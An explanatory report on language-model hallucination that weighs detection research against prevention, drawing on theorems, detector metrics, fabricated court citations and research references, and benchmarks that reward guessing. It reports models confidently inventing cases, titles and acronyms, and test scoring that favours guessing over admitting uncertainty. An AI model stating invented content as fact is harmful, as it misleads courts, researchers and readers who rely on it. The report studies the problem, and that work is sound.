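# Detecting fabricated content in language model output, and whether detection research should come before prevention

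## What counts as fabrication, detection and prevention

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state invented things as fact. A chatbot may cite a court case or a book that doesn't exist. Most researchers call this hallucination, and some prefer fabrication. Here, both words mean content that a model states as fact but that is false or has no support. Detection research looks for ways to tell whether a given output contains a fabrication. Prevention research tries to make models produce fewer of them. A funder with limited money has to decide which should come first, and the answer depends partly on how the two are distinguished.

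In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what PGGB stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund". DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None of them searched the web or answered "I don't know". All three expansions are wrong, and a diagram in the paper gives a real one, Production Guild of Great Britain.

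A detector takes "Perfect Guard Group Buy" as it stands and estimates whether it is wrong. It might search the web for the phrase, put the question to DeepSeek several more times to see whether the expansion changes, or read the numbers inside the model as it writes. The result is a flag or a score, and the wrong answer remains until somebody acts on it. (Claude's answer needs no machinery: no word in the fund's name begins with B.)

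Prevention happens before the model writes an answer. A developer could train the model to answer "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess, or give it a search tool so that it can look up the Guild's name first. Kalai and colleagues favour changing the tests developers use to compare models, since most of those tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

### How a model writes an answer

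A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes a basic chatbot as this next-word predictor applied repeatedly. Because of the randomness, the same question can produce different answers, each of which is called a sample. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At low temperature, the software almost always picks the most likely token.

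The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, each computed from the question and the tokens already written:

P(answer | question) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, multiplying them gives the answer a probability of 0.36. This is the chance that the model writes those exact words, not the chance that they are true. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three strings with one meaning. A model can spread its probability over many wordings of a correct answer, which makes each wording unlikely. It can also give a popular misconception a high probability.

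Before it produces these probabilities, the model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer turns it into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A small classifier, called a probe, can learn to predict from hidden states whether an answer is wrong.

Some detectors need data from inside the model that not everyone can see. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* sorts detectors by the access they need: white-box methods use internal states, grey-box methods use token probabilities, and black-box methods use only the text. When Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, they could not access GPT-4's token probabilities or hidden states, so they had to devise a version of their method that uses only the text.

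### True to the world and true to the source

Whether a statement is false depends on what it is checked against. Model output is factual if it agrees with the world and faithful if it agrees with a supplied source, such as an article to be summarised.

A summary can be true and still unfaithful to its source. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a news report that mentions only "Mr Juncker", which BART, an early summarising model, turned into "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The added first name and office were both correct. Cao and colleagues checked 2,838 names, dates and numbers in 800 BART summaries and found 862 that the model had added without support from the article, of which 441 were true. BART is long outdated, but Alansari and Luqman (2025),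 in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, still note that unsupported additions are often accurate.

Output can also be unfaithful by contradicting its source. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, the passage states that water has a smell. A summary that correctly calls water odourless is therefore unfaithful, whereas repeating the passage's false claim would be faithful. Researchers call contradictions of the source intrinsic hallucinations and unsupported additions extrinsic hallucinations.

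In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a reply counts as a hallucination depends on choices that researchers often leave unstated: what serves as the truth, how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarisation would probably mark that reply as a hallucination, while someone who works on trivia questions would not. Two working detectors can also disagree, because one that compares the reply with the passage will flag it and one that searches the web will pass it.

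Definitions differ on how to treat a claim when nobody can find evidence for or against it. Cao and colleagues' annotators counted a name as non-factual if an online search neither confirmed nor refuted it. Liu and colleagues would label such a claim "unknown" and would not automatically call it a hallucination. The definition at the start of this section takes the stricter view, because an unsupported expansion of PGGB serves a reader poorly whether or not anyone can prove that no such body exists.

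Detection results also depend on whether a detector grades whole answers or individual claims. A claim is the smallest statement that can be true or false by itself. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a model writes in one sentence that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and that his novels deal with alienation and surrealism. The claim about the novels is true, but the prize went to Jon Fosse. A detector that splits the sentence into claims gives two verdicts on it instead of one.

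### Errors that change and errors that persist

Asking a model the same question repeatedly separates unstable errors, which change from sample to sample, from errors that stay the same. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model for the target of Sotorasib, a cancer drug, it sometimes named the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D). The three PGGB answers aren't evidence of instability, since each came from a different model, but Horokh and Rizzo report that Claude Sonnet 4 alone produced both "Pacific Gas and Electric Company" and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau". In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a chatbot gives three different titles for Kalai's dissertation, all wrong.

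A model that learned a common misconception from its training data may repeat it in ten samples out of ten. A detector that compares samples cannot detect a stable error like this, because the samples all agree.

Another test is to reword the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered wrongly and tried up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five settings for how the software picks tokens. They called an error recoverable if any combination produced the right answer and unrecoverable if none did. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were recoverable and 36% were not, and in the remaining 2% the model at some point expressed uncertainty. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", the unrecoverable share dropped to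 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. These shares may be quite different in larger models. They also depend on how many variations are tried. An extra paraphrase can turn an unrecoverable error into a recoverable one but never the reverse, so the unrecoverable share is always an upper limit.

We can observe what a model answers under a given wording, but as *HACK* (2025) acknowledges, nobody can see directly what knowledge it encodes. This is a reason to be careful about saying that the model "knows" the answer in the recoverable cases, although *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) sorts errors by whether the model holds the relevant knowledge.

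Whether a model repeats an error consistently is separate from whether it can be prompted to give the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they know the right one. Resampling would mostly repeat such an error, but a different prompt can correct it. The dissertation titles seem to be the opposite case, because the answer kept changing and was never right. However, OpenAI does not report trying other wordings.

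The word "confabulation" is confusing here because it has two technical meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use it for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily between samples, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, still follows that usage. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no rewording, instruction or sampling setting corrects. The Sotorasib answer is Farquhar and colleagues' standard example of a confabulation, but Kim and colleagues' test would probably put it in the opposite class, "semantic illusion", because another run can produce the right answer. So when Farquhar and colleagues report that their method detects confabulations, and Kim and colleagues report that detectors miss them, the two findings do not conflict. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards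 agency, uses the word more loosely than either, for any false content that a system presents confidently.

From here on, this report replaces it with the plain terms stable, unstable, recoverable and unrecoverable. "Fabrication" also has a drawback. NIST notes in a footnote that some commenters object that the word makes software sound human. Here it implies no motive. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) treats the lack of intent to deceive as one difference between these errors and human misinformation.

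### Where the line runs

Detection means deciding whether an output contains a fabrication, either while it is being written or afterwards. Prevention means changing the model, its training, its evaluation or its inputs so that it fabricates less. Abstention, which is declining to answer or saying "I don't know", can come from either. A developer can train a model to abstain, or can run a detector on the model's output and withhold whatever it flags.

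Retrieval, the fetching of documents from a search engine or database, can also serve either detection or prevention. Alansari and Luqman list it under both detection and mitigation, a common term for anything that reduces the harm. Retrieval is prevention when the documents reach the model before it writes, because they are part of its input, and detection when a checker looks them up afterwards to test what the model wrote.

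This report treats post-editing, in which software finds a false passage and rewrites it, as a use of detection. The rewriting depends on finding the passage, and the underlying model fabricates as often as before, even if the reader sees less of it. Usage varies, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* includes self-checking, in which a prompt makes a model check its own draft, under mitigation. Some work combines detection and prevention, as when Cao and colleagues used their detector's verdicts as a reward signal to train a better summariser.

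### How to measure a detector

Kalai and colleagues used a simple detector in an experiment with GPT-5 and other models. They asked the models 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice and then checked whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. For GPT-5, this lowered the share of right answers from 49% to 42%. The share of wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%, a figure calculated from a second published score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

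These are rough counts per 1,000 questions, treating disagreement as a flag and assuming that the runs with and without the check involved the same answers. GPT-5 left the other 70 or so questions unanswered.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 300 | 140 | 440 |
| Right answers | 70 | 420 | 490 |
| Total | 370 | 560 | 930 |

- **Recall** is the share of fabrications that the detector flags: 300 of 440, or 68%.
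- The **false alarm rate** is the share of sound answers that it flags: 70 of 490, or 14%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are right: 300 of 370, or 81%.

The 140 wrong answers that went undetected are the ones GPT-5 gave consistently, as one would expect of stable errors. The precision looks good partly because the questions were so hard that 47% of answers were wrong before any checking (the base rate). If only a few answers in a hundred were wrong, the same recall and false alarm rate would give far lower precision, because most flags would fall on correct answers.

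Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the threshold above which an answer is flagged. A lower threshold catches more fabrications but also raises more false alarms. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen fabrication a higher score than a randomly chosen sound answer. Suppose two fabrications score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The fabrication scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0.

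AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different recall at a false alarm rate of 1%, which may be the most a busy user will tolerate.

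## The case for putting detection first

Some researchers think that detecting fabrications in the output of existing models should take priority over trying to eliminate fabrication. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, asking GPT-5 every question twice caught about two thirds of its wrong answers without any change to the model.

Cossio (2025) makes the most direct call for putting detection first. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* recommends "a strategic shift from attempting complete eradication to developing robust detection mechanisms", along with mitigation and human oversight. Alansari and Luqman end their survey by urging future research to focus on detectors that work across many subjects and models, though they give the point only a sentence and also ask for better benchmarks. Neither work compares what a research budget would achieve in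 detection and in prevention. *Who Checks the Citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), has the most developed argument but covers only law. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, an August 2026 survey, ranks neither detection nor prevention first and recommends coordinated measures at every stage, from training data to output.

No published work seems to set out the general argument in full. Pieced together from these authors and others who hold parts of it, it runs as follows:

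1. Some fabrication will remain, however good models become.
2. People use models so much that even a small rate of fabrication means a great many cases.
3. Most of the harm comes from fabrications that nobody notices.
4. A detector can work on a model that its user cannot retrain.
5. Without a way to find fabrications, nobody can tell whether prevention has worked.

Therefore, research on detection should come first.

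These five premises don't establish the conclusion on their own. Someone could accept them all and still fund prevention if a dollar spent on prevention removed more harm than a dollar spent on detection. The essay *detection is not a strategy* (2026) rejects the plan altogether, arguing that a reliable detector would need information the model did not have.

### The impossibility theorem

Cossio's claim that some fabrication will remain is based on a theorem. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that no language model can avoid hallucination entirely, given certain definitions of "model" and "hallucination".

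They replace the real world with a formal one. It contains every possible input text, numbered s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and a ground-truth function f that assigns exactly one correct output to each input. A model is any computable function from texts to texts, meaning any procedure that a computer could carry out and that always finishes. Developers train it for as long as they like on inputs paired with their correct outputs, and each additional example puts it in a new state. A model hallucinates if each of its states gives a wrong output for at least one input.

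The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Take any collection of models that a computer program could list, and number all their training states h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on. Then draw a table with a row for each state and a column for each input, and write in each cell what that state outputs. The corner of such a table might look like this, with single letters standing for whole answers:

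| | s₀ | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | **A** | C | B |
| h₁ | B | **B** | A |
| h₂ | A | C | **C** |
| Ground truth f | B | C | A |

The bottom row is the diagonal with each letter changed to the next one, and C changed to A. The state h₀ is therefore wrong about s₀, h₁ about s₁, and so on down the list. The list contains every state of every model in the collection, so each state is wrong about at least one input. The ground truth is also computable, because a computer can run each state on its input and change the result.

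This gives each state one guaranteed error. Xu and colleagues get infinitely many by choosing the truth about each input sᵢ so that it differs from the outputs of all the states h₀ to hᵢ. Then h₅, for example, is wrong about s₅ and every later input. The training states of any single model also form such a list, so the result covers every computable model. No model can therefore eliminate its hallucinations by checking its own work.

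The proof's weak point is that it starts from the models' answers and then constructs a truth that contradicts them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which restates the argument, acknowledges that the proof needs a ground truth from outside the set of models. But the meaning of PGGB does not depend on what GPT-5 answers. The theorem shows that no model could be right in every conceivable world, which is weaker than showing that every model must be wrong in ours. Xu and colleagues bridge the gap by treating the formal world as part of the real one. They also name some concrete tasks that are too hard for current models, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet, which takes time that grows exponentially with n. Failing at this for large n is a real limit, but it is a very different failure from inventing a court case.

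The theorem also doesn't establish how often models go wrong, because infinitely many inputs can still be a tiny share of what people ask. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which all models fail against the same fixed truth even when a question has several acceptable answers, but it also holds that the probability of hallucination can become negligible. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the diagonal argument to models that spread their probability over several answers, so randomness in a model's answers does not avoid the problem.

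Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to a model that can learn about the truth from something other than training examples, such as a search engine or a database. Many chatbots now have such a source because they search the web.

Another reply is that a model may abstain. Under the formal definition, "I don't know" counts as an error because it differs from the correct output, but in ordinary usage an admission of ignorance is not a fabrication. Xu and colleagues answer that their result concerns useful models, which must eventually answer something. Once a model answers a question outside its training data, somebody can construct a truth that contradicts the answer, so the model will hallucinate, in their words, "in some formal world". They thereby concede most of the point, because a model that answers only when it has good grounds might never state a falsehood in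 the actual world. Whether developers can train models to abstain at the right moments, and have any incentive to, is a practical question.

The same argument also rules out a perfect computable detector. If a detector passes an answer, we can choose a world in which the answer is false, and if it flags the answer, we can choose one in which the answer is true. Anyone who gives up on perfect prevention because of the theorem should therefore give up on perfect detection too, and access to a search engine exempts both from the theorem for the same reason. Prevention also doesn't have to eliminate fabrication to be the better investment. The first premise is still very plausible because actual models keep fabricating, but the theorem adds little support for it.

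### The arithmetic of harm

More than a billion people use AI. As an illustration, suppose that models give 100 million factual answers a day and that 1% of them contain a fabrication. That makes one million fabrications a day. A detector with 90% recall would catch 900,000 of them and leave 100,000. A simple formula covers cases like this:

expected harm = outputs × fabrication rate × share missed × harm per case

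| Situation | Fabrication rate | Share missed | Missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1% | 100% | 1,000,000 |
| Detector with 90% recall | 1% | 10% | 100,000 |
| Same detector, half the fabrications | 0.5% | 10% | 50,000 |
| Same fabrication rate, half the misses | 1% | 5% | 50,000 |

Halving the fabrication rate and halving the miss rate reduce harm equally, because the formula multiplies them. It also multiplies by the number of outputs, so if usage grew tenfold, either halving would prevent ten times as much harm. Scale is therefore a good reason to work on fabrication, but not a reason to favor detection or prevention.

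The cost of each halving could settle the question, and so could the way the factors affect each other, since they are probably not independent. Suppose a developer trains a model to abstain whenever its answers vary from sample to sample. This removes unstable errors, which a detector that compares samples would have caught anyway. If the fabrication rate falls to 0.5% but the detector's recall on the remaining errors falls to 80%, then 100,000 fabrications a day still get through, as many as before.

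Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that users rely on a model less critically as it comes to look more authoritative, an effect they call the "accuracy paradox". Prevention might therefore lower the fabrication rate while raising the share of fabrications that readers miss. Their argument about trust and regulation is conceptual, and they don't estimate the size of the effect. It may apply equally to detection, since people who trust a detector might stop checking whatever it doesn't flag.

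Some fabrications also do far more harm than others. Li and colleagues mention a Norwegian user who asked ChatGPT about himself and received an invented story that he had murdered his children. A wrong expansion of PGGB is trivial by comparison. A detector that catches 90% of all fabrications could still miss most of the serious ones if those are harder to find. The formula also ignores false alarms, which waste time and may lead users to switch the detector off.

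### Invented cases in court

The best-known incidents come from court filings, partly because judges put them on record. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers had reported the problem after failing to find the cases.

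Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, started a database of such decisions in April 2025. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that it held about 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them written that year. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Hicks notes that most involve people who represent themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate British tracker, which reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026 (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

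The total is still growing, but more slowly. Robert gives Charlotin's counts for 2026 as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better models and tools, and doubts that the cases are very numerous. If that is right, prevention is already reducing the best-known kind of fabrication. But a case can enter the database only after someone has noticed the fabrication and a court has mentioned it, so the counts for the latest quarters may still rise, and fabrications that nobody notices are never counted.

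Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then checked more than 8,000 case citations in two legal databases, counting a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference. The fabrication rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release in mid-2024, and rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

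Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's case for automated checking does not depend on that rise. Newer models also put more citations into each document and choose less famous cases, which take longer to verify. A brief with 8 citations at a 5% fabrication rate and a brief with 20 citations at 2% both contain 0.4 fabricated citations on average, but the second has 12 more citations to check. They also expect cheap drafting to increase the number of filings, so the work of checking would grow even as models improve. This is a stronger argument than the appeal to scale alone, because prevention doesn't remove that work until fabrication is rare enough for people to stop checking. However, GPT-5.1 is a year old, and the experiment can't show whether the models of 2026 caused the decline that Charlotin sees.

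People can find a fabrication and still fail to fix it. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware. In January 2026, the defendants complained to the court that the other side's brief quoted words no judge had written and attributed made-up rules to real cases. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without checking its citations. He or she also filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, and the defendants had to write to the court again.

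*AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report from November about a senior prosecutor for England's Crown Prosecution Service who also relied on a nonexistent case. Two High Court judges called the explanation for the error unsatisfactory. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search, so connecting a model to the web does not guarantee that its citations are real.

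### Invented references in research

Scientific papers are easier to audit than court filings because their references are indexed and an auditor doesn't have to wait for a judge. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the journal archive PubMed Central. They searched for each title in two large scholarly indexes, used a small language model to clean up or exclude entries that didn't match, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

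Some references always fail such a search because of typing errors or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the failure rate from before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. Projecting to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025. In PubMed Central, even a rate of about one reference in 370 meant an estimated 8,140 invented references a month, which supports the second premise.

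Most of the rise came from papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed to match, rather than from a few careless authors. The invented references therefore sit among many sound ones, where a reader is unlikely to look for them. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references passed arXiv's moderation, although the moderators' job does not include auditing reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after editing and peer review.

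These results are probably the best evidence that fabrications go unnoticed even where experts are supposed to check. They less clearly support the case for more detection research. Checking whether a title exists is among the easiest detection problems, as Zhao and colleagues say, and software for it already exists. An editor who ran it would catch many of these references without new research. Research matters more for the cases the audit leaves out, such as a citation to a real paper that does not support the claim.

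The audit does give a reason for urgency. Google Scholar lists a growing number of publications that do not exist, because other papers cite them. Someone who looks up a fabricated title may find it there and conclude that the publication is real. Language models also train on open-access papers, so new models may learn references that older models fabricated. A prevention method that arrives in five years would not remove the fabricated references that have accumulated by then, but a detector could.

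### Invented references in government documents

Litigants have a reason to check their opponents' citations, and scientists have reviewers and searchable indexes. Zhao and colleagues expect fabrications to be more common and harder to find in writing without comparable indexes, such as government reports, clinical notes and journalism. They audited only research papers, so they have not measured this.

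Governments have published fabrications as well. Zhao and colleagues cite a US report on children's health as an example of policy reports with invented content. In May 2025, reporters at the news site NOTUS found that it cited nonexistent studies. *'Cognitive surrender' fuels AI hallucinations* (Malinga, 2026) reports that South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy after the discovery of references that nobody could verify. The article also covers a talk by Willy Seyama, an entrepreneur who thinks organisations will need a verification layer "regardless of how models improve". Seyama has an interest in the claim because he has developed such a product, but a check before publication could have caught the problems in both government documents.

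### Closed models and the problem of measurement

A hospital or law firm that uses a commercial chatbot cannot retrain it but can still inspect what it writes. In *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, describe a system for managing fabrications that starts with detection. When the bank cannot see a model's token probabilities, it can sample several answers and compare them, ask the model to rate its own confidence, or check the output against a database.

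Some detectors also carry over from one developer's models to another's. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and trained a small classifier to identify invented ones from the text of the reference alone. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.876 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.834 on a model whose citations were not in its training data. That makes it useful for a first screening, but not nearly accurate enough to settle whether a particular reference is invented.

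The argument from closed models has two gaps. First, the same hospital can try to prevent fabrication without retraining the model, by supplying documents, inviting the model to say "I don't know", or buying from a different company. Second, a developer's fix reaches everyone who uses the model, including people who would never install a detector, such as litigants without a lawyer. They account for most of the court cases, and many of them don't know that a chatbot can invent a case.

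The remaining claim is that prevention depends on detection for its measurements. Pesaranghader and Li add that detection helps to choose the remedy, since giving the model current documents is likely to work better than retraining it if outdated information caused the error. But measuring prevention doesn't always require a full detector. Kalai and colleagues counted GPT-5's wrong answers by using questions with known answers. Known answers are enough to compare two models in a laboratory, although a detector for everyday use has to work without them.

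The claim is much stronger outside the laboratory. In *A Typology of Typos*, Sobel, Liu and Park (2026) searched millions of American legal filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations, even though Charlotin's database and the Princeton compilation by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson each contain over a thousand incidents. One explanation they offer is that people were already bad at citing cases. A thousand fabrications spread over millions of filings would affect fewer than one filing in a thousand, and ordinary mistakes could easily hide an increase of that size. Until researchers can distinguish model fabrications from lawyers' typing errors at this scale, it will be hard to say how much improvements in models have reduced fabricated citations in court filings.

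## The case for putting prevention first

Supporters of prevention start from the causes of fabrication, of which Kalai and colleagues give the most developed account. They argue that the first stage of training leaves a model with some errors even if its training text contains none, and that these errors persist because popular tests of AI models reward guessing. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI.

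The article matters here because it identifies a cause of fabrication that developers could remove without new technology, by scoring their models differently. It doesn't claim that prevention research deserves more money than detection research.

### From recognising errors to writing them

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Later stages turn the model into a chatbot that follows instructions and sometimes declines to answer. The theorems concern the model immediately after pretraining.

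The main theorem connects writing answers with the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. A model that never writes false answers must give them almost no probability, so its probabilities could be used to tell true answers from false ones. A model whose probabilities do not separate the two will therefore write some false answers.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues take a finite set of plausible answers and divide it into valid answers, V, and errors, E. The text that the model learns from contains only valid answers. In the judging task, half of the examples come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. An answer passes as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of examples that this rule gets wrong. The theorem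 is:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the chance that the model writes a false answer. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies in the text.

Suppose somebody asks for a birthday that the model never saw in training. One date is right and 364 are wrong. With no information about which is right, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies all the valid examples and none of the errors, so its misclassification rate is one half. Here δ is zero, so the error rate must be at least 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

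The factor of two comes from the design of the judging task. Half of the examples are errors, so each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the task. If the rule accepts an error as valid, the model must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, and therefore writes it more than twice as often as it appears in the task. The rule can also wrongly reject valid answers. A calibrated model writes low-probability answers as often as they occur in the training text. Valid answers below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the low-probability output must be errors.

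δ is the gap between how often the model's own answers exceed the threshold and how often answers in the training text do. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero because, if it were large, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a constant (and rescaling the rest) would improve the model's predictions, and training tends to make such improvements.

A model can avoid the bound by being poorly calibrated. Suppose "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer to the birthday question, and a model always gives it, while the training text gives the date. All of the model's answers lie above the threshold and none of the training text does, so δ is 1. The bound becomes 2 × ½ − 2/364 − 1, which is negative, so it doesn't require the model to make any errors. This model never fabricates, but it is bad at predicting text. Kalai and colleagues accept that a well-trained chatbot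 should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Their bounds therefore apply to calibrated pretrained models and not to every chatbot, whereas the impossibility theorem of Xu and colleagues covers all computable models.

The theorem does not show that detection is easy. The errors in the judging task are random, so a good model would rarely produce most of them. A detector in use has to judge the errors that the model does produce, which are usually ones to which the model assigns a high probability.

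### Facts that appear only once

When OpenAI asked a chatbot for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays are an example of what the article calls arbitrary facts, because no pattern connects a person to a date. For such facts, a second theorem gives a simpler bound. The fabrication rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

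Facts the model has seen only once matter, even though it could memorise them, because they indicate how many facts it has never seen. The reasoning goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of birthday questions will concern one that was not in the text, and a guess has one chance in 365 of being right.

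The exact bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts three corrections from the 20%. They are 2/|E|, δ and a term that depends on the number of training examples, N:

(35 + 6 ln N) / √N

For a million examples, this last correction is almost 12 percentage points, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to under 8%, even if δ is zero. For a billion examples, the correction is about half a point and the guaranteed minimum is 19%. The bound also assumes that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic but expect more errors when the assumption fails. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the predicted relationship.

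The theorem fits some familiar behaviour. Models rarely get the capital of a country wrong, because every capital appears many times in their training text. But the theorem doesn't fit invented references, the best-documented fabrications so far. Authors list their publications on web pages and CVs and in other papers, so few titles should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause here is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

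Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the previous two. After "She was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", which gives it no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If sentences with "She" and "He" are equally common, it must complete them wrongly at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Modern models don't have this problem, so better model design can remove some errors that would persist with more training data.

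Preventing fabrication may require different remedies for different errors. A better model may stop inventing titles of papers it has seen hundreds of times. No model can work out a birthday it has never seen, so it has to look the date up or abstain. Adding many "I don't know" replies to the pretraining text isn't enough, because the bound already accounts for them.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

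Developers try to remove these errors after pretraining, and many of their methods work. But they usually choose between methods by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any test that marks answers only as right or wrong and gives no credit for abstaining.

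They illustrate the problem with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the same 4,326 questions that they put to GPT-5:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models were prompted to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored 21.8% and o4-mini 20.2%. Most of o4-mini's lead therefore seems to have come from guessing more often, not from knowing more.

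In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, an unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. They argue that a separate hallucination test wouldn't change much if training a model to abstain lowers its scores on most of the other tests.

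Subtracting points for errors changes the incentive. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs L points. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of:

p − L × (1 − p)

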